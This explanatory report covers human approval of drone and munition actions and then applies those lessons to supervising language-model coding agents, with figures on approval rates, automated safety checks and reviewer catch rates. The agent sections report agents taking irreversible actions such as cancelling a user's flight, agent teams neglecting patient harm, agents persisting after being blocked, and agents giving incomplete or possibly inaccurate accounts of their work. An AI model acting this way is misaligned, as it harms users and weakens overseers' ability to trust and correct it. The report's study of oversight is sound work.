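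Returning home is a common default, but the aircraft must know where home is. Pilot Institute's *Lost Link Emergency Procedures*, a training firm's guide, notes that a drone without GPS may fail to start its return and may drift. One source of interference can disrupt both the link and satellite positioning, so a plan that treats the two failures as independent will underestimate the risk of losing both.

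A return plan that works for one aircraft may fail for a hundred. If the ground station loses power, every aircraft may start home at once. With one landing every 20 seconds, the last would wait 33 minutes. A designer could assign several landing sites, or let aircraft with full batteries keep searching while the others land.

Under the planned ICAO rules, automatic collision avoidance stays on while an aircraft's link is lost. Diotalevi reports that ICAO's panel therefore wants to warn military pilots that the aircraft may turn away when they try to intercept it.

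### Three aircraft lost in 2017

On 21 August 2017, a US Air Force Predator flying from Incirlik in Turkey lost its satellite link at 13,000 feet, about 90 minutes into its mission. It was supposed to fly a pre-programmed emergency mission, but according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019), it never attempted to and crashed in the south-east of the country. Nobody was hurt, and the loss exceeded $5 million.

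An analyst from the manufacturer, General Atomics, thought the likely cause was a fault in the aircraft's main control module or an internal circuit board. The investigators disputed his explanation of how the module was damaged. If he was right that the module was at fault, a single failure may have both cut the link and disabled the aircraft's response to losing it, which is a reason for a fallback not to depend on the component whose failure triggers it.

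Two other losses that year show different limits. In May, a Reaper crashed after its crew lost the signal as the aircraft was trying to land (Air Force Times, *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost*, 2018). An aircraft that close to the ground has little time to respond. In September, another Predator lost its link and never regained it. The U.S. Air Force could not establish why, and nobody had found the wreckage when its investigation ended.

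These cases do not show how often lost-link procedures fail, because an aircraft that loses its link and flies home safely does not generate an accident report.

### Approval before contact is lost

An aircraft can do more than protect itself if an operator has approved some decisions in advance. Each approval should be limited by place, time and task. For example, an operator might allow Aircraft 41 to search the ravine and two side valleys until 15:10 and to make detours of up to five minutes, but not to mark any area as fully searched.

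The time limit matters because the facts behind an approval change. Suppose there is a constant chance λ per minute that the key fact stops being true. After *t* minutes it still holds with probability e^(−λ*t*). If acting gains *B* when the fact holds and loses *H* when it does not, acting is worthwhile only while:

*t* < ln(1 + *B*/*H*) / λ

With a 2% chance of change per minute, the results are:

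| Action approved in advance | Harm if the fact has changed | Approval should expire after |
|---|---|---|
| Detour to inspect an object | A quarter of the gain | 80 minutes |
| Leave the ravine for another aircraft | Equal to the gain | 35 minutes |
| Send the ground party to a different valley | 4 times the gain | 11 minutes |
| Land in a clearing that looked empty on video | 99 times the gain | 30 seconds |

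A single expiry time for all approvals would be too short for detours or far too long for landings. While the link works, each contact is a chance to renew approvals that are about to expire.

In a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli considers a munition that loses its communications link and satellite navigation while operating within limits a commander has approved. He argues that its software should withdraw permissions at once when the evidence for them degrades, but restore them slowly, so that a single good position fix does not cancel half a minute of bad data. He also argues that an approval should lapse if the target track or software version behind it changes.

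Similarly, under the ICAO rule, a lost link counts as restored only after a pilot acts. Oktenli argues for his proposal but does not test it, and he lets the recovery rule vary with the weapon and the mission. US policy already limits what a weapon may do without contact. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

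### Jamming and delegation

Civil rules treat a lost link as a rare fault, but in Ukraine drones routinely lose their links because both sides jam radio signals on a large scale. Jamming can easily stop a drone that needs its operator throughout the flight, so developers have a strong reason to move decisions on board.

The clearest example of use at the front is the Ukrainian cargo system, whose drones navigate themselves without GPS until an operator takes over for the final minutes. A battalion's deliveries are stronger evidence than a company's demonstration, even though the account comes from Ukraine's defence ministry. But the battalion may have doubled its deliveries because one person could manage several drones, so the figure does not measure how well the drones fly without a link. Militarnyi's reports of coordinated combat groups also do not show that those groups make important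 decisions alone.

Manufacturers advertise software that can finish an attack after the link fails if an operator has already chosen the target. Because the companies pick the conditions for their sales demonstrations, a successful one does not establish how often the software would follow the wrong object in combat.

People still control the part of the cargo flight closest to the front, where a link is probably hardest to maintain. Jamming therefore creates pressure to automate the stage at which human judgement is most useful. Oktenli considers the related objection that an enemy who knows a weapon loses permissions without good signals will jam all the time. He replies that keeping full authority on poor evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would instead let a weapon that may no longer attack keep navigating, observing, relaying data or returning.

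### Separated groups and late answers

An outage can also split a team. Suppose forty of the hundred aircraft are behind a ridge, in contact with one another but not with the operators. If the hikers walk into a village, the other sixty stop searching while the forty carry on, which wastes flying time but does no other harm.

Shared approvals are riskier because more than one group may act on them. If an operator has agreed that "one aircraft" may drop a radio beside a hut, two groups that cannot contact each other may each send one. Naming a particular aircraft prevents the duplicate, but the radio may never arrive if that aircraft has crashed. Duplication is acceptable for a harmless delivery, since two radios are better than none, but an approval for anything dangerous should name one aircraft and lapse if that aircraft cannot act.

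When contact returns, the operators face a backlog. If each of the forty aircraft has one question waiting and an answer takes 30 seconds, two operators need ten minutes to answer them all. If they also have to confirm each restored link, at ten seconds per link, that adds more than three minutes.

Much of the backlog of requests should never reach operators. The aircraft can delete requests whose default action has already been taken, withdraw those that a teammate has settled, and combine duplicates. The ICAO standards require time stamps on link messages and priority for flight control messages over routine status reports. A team could also prioritize its requests, sending those with the closest deadlines first.

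An outage also makes late answers more likely, so each answer should identify its request and carry an expiry time. Before asking anything new, the aircraft should report what it did while out of contact, because an operator who thinks Aircraft 41 is still in the ravine will base the answer on the wrong location.

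## Permission to strike in cooperative munition teams

Nobody can undo a strike, whereas an operator who sends Aircraft 41 to the wrong ravine because of an outdated report can call the aircraft back. A commander also has to answer for a strike under the law of war, so it matters who approved it and on what evidence. That evidence quickly goes out of date, because vehicles can drive off and civilians can walk into view while a request waits in a queue.

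Evidence for a strike can be very convincing and still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

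Ramos thinks software might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat. His story supports the first view better than the second, since an experienced person with several sources of information made the mistake. Agreement between sources can be even weaker evidence in a munition team, because three munitions that report the same vehicle may all run the same recognition software, and a single flaw can then produce three matching reports.

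### From LOCAAS to cooperating teams

The first wide area search munition, the low-cost autonomous attack system (LOCAAS), sent no requests. It was a miniature aircraft whose turbojet could run for up to 30 minutes. It used laser radar and automatic target recognition to find mobile ground targets, as Sycara and Scerri describe. People made their decisions before launch, when they chose where to send it and what it should look for.

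These munitions communicated in order to cooperate. The 200 munitions in the simulation by Scerri and colleagues supported a crewed aircraft. *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams* (Polvichai, Sycara and Scerri, 2006) lists other jobs for such munitions, including reconnaissance, damage assessment and relaying communications. Many of their requests would therefore be about coordination, as all requests were in the 80-munition simulation.

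Suppose one operator on the crewed aircraft has to approve every strike, and the munitions can fly for 30 minutes, as LOCAAS can. If each request takes 45 seconds to assess, the operator can answer at most 40 before the fuel runs out, even if they do nothing else. A team of 200 munitions could easily send more than that.

### What the operator approves

A request to strike should let the operator judge the evidence and not just the software's conclusion. It should include the image, the time and place of the observation, the classification and its known error rate, any sign of people nearby, and what the munition could not observe, such as the far side of a building. If no answer comes, the munition should not strike, an approach called management by consent.

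The operator's answer needs a definite scope. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons largely by this scope. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon that can select and engage targets without further operator input once activated is autonomous, even if an operator can override it.

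| What the operator approves | What the software still has to determine | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | Whether the object in view is still that vehicle | Semi-autonomous |
| One particular group of vehicles | Which vehicles belong to the group | Semi-autonomous |
| Any vehicle of one model, within a set area and period | Which objects are targets at all | Autonomous |
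| Any vehicle of one model, anywhere and at any time | Which objects are targets, where and when | The Pentagon cannot field it |

The last row follows Scharre (2023) in *NOTEWORTHY*. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive, and he interprets the 2023 limits on time and geography as ruling out weapons that have neither a time limit nor a geographic one.

LOCAAS would belong in the third row. A similar munition with the same sensor and engine could belong in the first if it waited for an operator to select each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. An armed force can change doctrine much faster than it can rebuild a weapon, so a munition's category alone gives limited assurance of what it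 will do in a later war.

### When approval expires

Suppose a request waits two minutes in the queue, the operator studies it for 30 seconds, and the munition then needs a minute to reach the target. The evidence is three and a half minutes old when the munition strikes. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second could be 2.1 kilometres away by then. Assuming the 2% chance of change per minute used earlier for advance approvals, there is a 7% chance that a key fact behind the strike, such as the absence of civilians, no longer holds.

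The time limit on an approval should therefore start at the observation, not the operator's answer. If a request waits five minutes and the approval then lasts two minutes from the answer, it could permit a strike based on a seven-minute-old image. A short limit may leave too little time to act, but the munition can keep the target in view and send newer images for the operator to confirm. If it loses sight of the target, the approval should lapse, because the next object it finds may be a different one.

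An operator can also withdraw approval after learning, for example, that friendly troops have entered the area. But a jammed link may block the withdrawal, leaving only the expiry time to limit the harm. Under a related requirement in the 2023 directive, a weapon must end an engagement or obtain further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended.

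### When another munition takes over

Munitions sometimes fail, run low on fuel or lose contact after an operator has approved a strike. In a token system, the munition's role then passes to another member of the team, but whether the approval should pass with it is a separate question.

The argument for letting one munition pass its permission to strike to another is that the operator approved the target, which has not changed. A second request takes more of the operator's time, and the evidence ages while the munition waits for an answer. The 2023 directive does not settle whether permission can be passed on, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers which targets the operator selected but not which munition the operator intended to use.

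But the replacement has to find the target again, perhaps from a different angle, and may mistake another vehicle for the approved one. It may also arrive several minutes later, after people have moved into the area. If the first munition has only lost its radio, both could strike, as can happen whenever team members share an approval but can't communicate.

The rule for split teams, that a dangerous approval should name one aircraft, therefore suits strikes too. The team can reassign the role freely, but the permission stays with the munition that received it. The replacement can fly towards the area and prepare a new request, which the operator can answer quickly because they already know the earlier evidence. An operator who wants to allow substitution could name the possible replacements in advance and require a new identification of the target.

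The system has to prevent duplicate strikes when the first munition stops communicating. The standard solution in distributed computing is a lease, a permission that expires automatically at a fixed time. If Munition 12 holds a 60-second permission and goes silent after 20 seconds, the team waits at least another 40 seconds, plus a margin for differences between clocks, before another munition can receive permission. By then, Munition 12's software will have ended its permission without needing a message. The delay may lose the opportunity, but that is usually less harmful than a second, unapproved strike.

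### The Air Force experiment

The US Air Force Research Laboratory tested how well people could manage these munitions with and without coordination software. *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) describes four experiments on finding targets with several small aircraft. The first three dealt with watching video, and the last with wide area search munitions.

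*Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, 2009) gives the results of that last experiment. Twelve men who worked at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base used a laptop to assign 4, 8 or 16 simulated munitions to targets. In manual mode, they authorized each pairing of munition and target separately. In cooperative mode, software coordinated the munitions, which waited until the participant had authorized all the pairings. Each man completed nine trials for every combination of mode and team size, after three practice trials.

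The first figure in each cell is for cooperative mode and the second for manual mode. The published table gives no unit for the times, which are presumably in seconds.

| Average | 4 munitions | 8 munitions | 16 munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority targets hit | 3.33 / 3.27 | 6.66 / 6.55 | 12.30 / 12.52 |
| Time to plan | 22 / 39 | 36 / 61 | 70 / 105 |
| Time from authorization to the last strike | 117 / 63 | 125 / 66 | 148 / 75 |
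| Spread of strike times (standard deviation) | 2.2 / 10.2 | 1.5 / 17.6 | 9.1 / 27.4 |
| Workload score | 13.9 / 28.8 | 15.4 / 39.0 | 21.2 / 51.2 |

The software reduced planning time and workload and brought the strikes closer together in time, but it did not significantly change the number of targets hit. Manual mode took less time after authorization because each munition flew directly to its target, while in cooperative mode some took longer routes so that all would arrive together. With 16 munitions, participants rated their own ability to time the strikes together at 3.8 out of 5 in cooperative mode and 1.5 in manual mode.

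A person chose and authorized the targets in both modes, so the experiment supports letting software handle timing and routing, but not the decision to strike. It also provides little evidence about wrong strikes, because the 648 trials produced only two false alarms, too few for Carretta and colleagues to compare the modes. Participants could check a poster of potential targets beside the laptop, and real evidence would rarely be so clear.

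The planning times raise a concern about larger teams. With 16 munitions, participants spent about 4.4 seconds per munition in cooperative mode and 6.6 in manual mode. That was enough time to match simulated targets to pictures, but it would leave little time to consider whether civilians are nearby or whether the image is out of date. Participants reported high confidence throughout, averaging 4.75 out of 5.

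### Directive 3000.09 in 2026

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement before launch by setting the targets, area and period, so a person need not approve every strike. People often assume that the policy requires such approval. An Army colonel working on defences against drones said so in February 2021, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected him.

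Under the 2023 version, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment require a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no intended autonomous mode. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

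The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) also dropped the clause that kept semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets when communications were degraded or lost.

Deleting the clause changed less in practice than it might seem. A munition that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs senior review under the 2023 text. The 2012 version also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside the clause. Under either version, a semi-autonomous munition may continue towards a target that an operator has already selected. If it can't finish within the intended time and area, it has to stop, because it can't obtain further input without a link. However, designers now have to work out from the definitions what the old clause stated plainly.

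The wording may have changed again. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of faster fielding, compressed testing and reduced human judgement. The deadline fell on 3 September. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article published that week in the Washington Examiner, still treated the revision as an open opportunity. It is unclear whether a new version had taken effect by December, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rule.

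Congress may also set limits. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that a Senate defense bill would require human judgement in attack planning that uses AI and would put some of the directive's testing rules into law.

### How far to delegate

The military case for delegation is strongest when there may be no time for a person to approve each shot, as when many missiles attack a ship at once. The 2023 directive therefore exempts certain defensive weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. Scharre notes that the exemption now covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and no longer requires people to be in the same place as the weapon. The exemption does not cover munitions that search for targets to attack.

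A second argument for delegation is that jamming would block every strike that needs a new approval. Holding fire can also lead to deaths on the munitions' own side, and the 2023 directive states that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Supporters would let a commander approve, before contact is lost, a class of targets within a limited area and period.

The safety of autonomous strikes depends heavily on where they happen. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor. He contrasts these settings with a city street, where a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Limiting where and when the weapons can operate helps in all of these settings, but on the street it does not remove the need to interpret what people are doing.

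The International Committee of the Red Cross would set firmer limits. Since 2021 it has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, with human supervisors able to intervene in time. A pre-approved search for one model of military vehicle might meet these conditions in an empty desert, but probably not in a town.

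States disagree about whether new law is needed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and that campaigners want regulation or a ban. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for further consultations. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and 15 states abstained. The main talks, in Geneva, require consensus, so a few states can block an agreement that most support.

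Scharre explains that the United States has built its position in the UN talks around "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase can cover both a person approving each target and a commander approving an area in advance, which makes it flexible but hard to enforce. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of these weapons.

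### What is known about current programmes

There is little public information about human approval in cooperative munitions. One of the better-documented projects is Golden Horde, in which the US Air Force Research Laboratory linked small guided bombs by radio. The laboratory said the bombs could choose only from predefined targets and could not break rules loaded before the flight. In the first test, in December 2020, two bombs exchanged information as planned, but a software-loading error kept the resulting commands from reaching their navigation systems, so both went to a preset failsafe location. People had approved the options before release, so no operator had to answer a request in flight.

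Later programmes are harder to assess. The Pentagon discloses little about which weapons go through review under Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It is also reorganizing its drone forces, and a new command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The milestones she lists cover the command's leader, career fields and legal powers, but not who will approve a strike.

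## What carries over to language-model agents

Armed forces publish little about how people approve strikes, but software companies have published detailed figures on how people approve the actions of language-model agents. These agents are programs in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, chooses actions such as editing a file, running a command or sending an email. Like drones, they request permission to act and information they lack. Research on drone teams suggests four rules for handling such requests: compare the value of an answer with what would be lost by waiting, rank requests by the harm at stake rather than by order of arrival, plan the default action before asking, and measure how many decisions people actually examine.

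### How often agents ask and people approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most prompts were probably harmless, so these rates alone do not prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

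People change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, which amounts to moving from management by consent towards management by exception. However, people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start.

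Claude Code also stops by itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to have the user choose between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to request missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

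Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second model, rather than the user, checks risky actions. The code editor Cursor has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

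### Whether models ask at the right time

An agent that stops at every doubt loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, as Anthropic points out, but one that never stops has to guess. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured both errors. They took 300 programming and database tasks and, in each, left three to five necessary facts missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could ask a simulated person for them. These are the results for the database tasks, with up to three attempts at each:

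| Model | Tasks solved with all facts given | Tasks solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The two GPT models mostly failed to ask. Gemini found more of the gaps, but nearly two-thirds of its questions addressed none of them. The fall in solved tasks overstates how badly the models judged each gap, because solving a task requires every missing fact. An agent with an 80% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 41% of the time. The simulated person also answered only questions about the planted gaps, while a real colleague might have given useful answers to other questions. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.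 Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for finding gaps and asking relevant questions, and it improved at both.

A model that solves tasks well may still act when it should decline or ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and decline or ask in the other. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs, and this ability was largely independent of how well a model solved tasks.

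Agents may also fail to ask for help when they already have evidence that they need it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models solvable repair tasks and then broke the working environment, for instance by making the source folder read-only. The researchers marked the step at which the error messages were enough to show that only outside help would work. Agents reached that step in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs used all 80 allowed steps.

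Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person cut that 34% to 6.7%. It also led agents in ten runs to give up on a temporary fault that would have cleared on a retry. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool, so Chen and colleagues gave it a simple monitor that recognized telltale sequences of errors and reminded the model to review its options. Handovers rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs, and repairs completed after a script removed the obstacle rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The monitor serves much the same purpose as a drone's test for stalled progress.

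### Nobody's job in particular

In a team, an agent may notice a problem and leave it for another agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It was impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget.

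With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's record on one task is therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies will behave on another.

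Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem alone because someone else could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task, though the link was much weaker for the recommender.

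Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did having the coders review each other's work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. Operators who share a pool of drones can have the same problem. A lead agent could also combine a team's problems into one request to a person, but these teams had no person to ask. The experiments covered only Claude models.

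### Weighing an answer against the wait

Some research on language-model agents uses part of the comparison behind the time-out rule for drones. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model hands a task to a stronger one when the expected benefit exceeds that of continuing alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures a question's value by how much it reduces uncertainty about what the user wants.

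The handover rule works only if the weaker model's estimates are well calibrated, meaning that it succeeds in about 70% of the cases where it estimates a 70% chance of success. There is little evidence for the rule in deployed agents. Its support comes mainly from simulation, and it covers handing over to a stronger model rather than to a person, who may be unavailable. Neither Anthropic's nor Cursor's account of its automated check mentions estimating how long a user will take to reply.

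Each request also uses some of the reviewer's attention, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) includes this in its calculation. Turan labelled 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately difficult, and set a penalty of 50 points for letting through a forbidden action and 1 point for a needless request. With those penalties, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a forbidden action exceeds 2%, and the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to the reviewer.

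The answer changed when Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request. Sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% through. Because the simulation assumes that people tire, it could hardly have favoured unlimited review, but it shows how a policy that looks safest for each single request can be worse over all of them.

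### Ranking requests by harm

Developers already sort actions by harm before a person sees them. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead, because the user can review and undo the edits, while commands with wider effects go to the automated check. Users also sort actions by harm. Of the 115 software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

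This sorting determines which requests reach a person, but not the order in which the person sees them. No published experiment appears to have tested that order with real reviewers and coding agents. The closest evidence is the simulation by Wang, Liu and Wang, which measured delay and effort but not harm.

Ranking by harm also requires some agreement about what is harmful. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones did.

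Requests should be ranked by the harm of leaving them unanswered. A request to delete a customer database is dangerous to approve, but it can wait safely if the agent will not act without permission. A question about a broken payment page is more urgent, even though a wrong answer would do less damage.

### Planning the default first

When the automated check blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it asks the user. Anthropic says the process ends if it is running without an interface for asking. This sequence resembles a drone's lost-link procedure. Cursor's agent also tries another approach before it interrupts anyone. Neither company has published a test that isolates the benefit of these defaults.

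People seem reluctant to decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

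The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who approved every action separately. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, a person had approved 133 at the time. The study is weak evidence against advance decisions because most participants did not make any. An "ask" rule does not specify what the agent should do if the user never replies.

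### Measuring what people examine

Anthropic tested how closely people read requests by replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, much as a supervisor might insert a known-wrong proposal into a drone operator's queue. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

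Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its check worked. The testers were not protecting their own files, so programmers working on their own projects may be more careful. The check also did somewhat worse on a small set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted, missing 17% of them. Still, the test is evidence against assuming that people review an action whenever they are prompted to approve it. The result also contrasts with what people report about themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, although 33.6% admitted they had become less careful over time.

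The published counts also show that a tired reviewer adds little to the check. The check missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers caught 6 of those (about 5%). Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

### Where the comparison fails

A coding agent can wait overnight without draining a battery, and version-control software keeps earlier copies of its files. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its programming interface were irreversible. Language-model agents can therefore wait for consent far more often than UAVs in flight can, and short time-outs matter less. However, an agent may realize too late that an action is irreversible. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancelled a user's flight, then found no suitable replacement and reported the problem when the user no longer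 had a booking.

Requests from software can also take longer to judge. For Aircraft 57, the operator checks whether an image shows a person, but a coding agent may request approval for a script whose effects depend on everything inside it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects. Handover notes can also leave the reader with more to find out. A language model that graded the notes collected by Chen and colleagues judged 74.1% sufficient to act on, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done or tested.

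Errors may also spread further. Drones can share a flaw in their recognition software, but in a coding team the same model may write the code, review it and decide whether to ask for help. If a hundred agents each had an independent 5% chance of misreading an instruction, about five would misread it, and the work of the other ninety-five might expose the mistake. A hundred copies of one model given the same instruction might all misread it, and then none would ask for help. Shared errors could be one reason peer review helped the Claude teams so little, although the reviewers' narrow roles may explain it equally well.

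An agent can also misreport its own need for help. A drone's overdue-plan alarm depends on a clock, but an agent's report that it has no problems comes from the same model that is doing the work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of respondents had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. These are reasons to trigger help requests with signals from outside the model, such as elapsed time, repeated errors or failed tests.

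### One reviewer and a hundred coding agents

Suppose a hundred agents each propose 20 potentially damaging actions an hour, and 10 of those 2,000 actions are harmful. A single reviewer would have 1.8 seconds for each action. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each would get through 720 an hour and, at the 5% catch rate of tired testers, would stop about one harmful action every five or six hours.

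A better policy puts an automated check first. With the error rates that Anthropic measured, a 17% miss rate and false alarms on 0.4% of harmless actions, the check would block about 8 harmful and 8 harmless actions an hour. Suppose the agents find a safer route in half of those cases and send the rest to the reviewer. Irreversible actions always need a person's approval, and at 0.8% there are 16 of them. Each agent also asks one question about its task every five hours. The remaining figures are assumptions:

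| Request | Per hour | Minutes each | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | 16 | 1.5 | The agent does not act, and turns to other work |
| Blocked action with no safer route | 8 | 1 | The action stays blocked |
| Question about the task | 20 | 0.5 | After 15 minutes, the agent makes the choice that is easiest to undo and records it |
| Planted test | 2 | 1.5 | The software withdraws the test and records a miss |

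This comes to 45 minutes of work an hour. If requests arrive at random, they wait about three minutes on average, which does little harm to an agent that can pause. The software prioritizes the request that would do the most damage if left unanswered. A lead agent on each project merges duplicate questions.

The reviewer's workload depends heavily on the check's block rate. At Cursor's rate of 4%, there would be 80 blocks an hour, and reviewing half of them would take 40 minutes, not counting other work. Doubling the fleet would create 87 minutes of work an hour, which would require a second reviewer or fewer requests per agent.

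The check misses 1.7 harmful actions an hour. If half of those are irreversible, that half will reach the reviewer anyway. If the reviewer catches 5% of them, as the testers did with commands the check had missed, the 24 minutes an hour the reviewer spends on irreversible actions will stop one harmful action every 23 hours. At a 50% catch rate, the same effort would stop one every two or three hours. Sixteen clearly explained requests an hour should be easier to read well than hundreds of routine prompts, but nobody has measured by how much. After 30 hours of work, 60 planted tests would be enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 13 percentage points.
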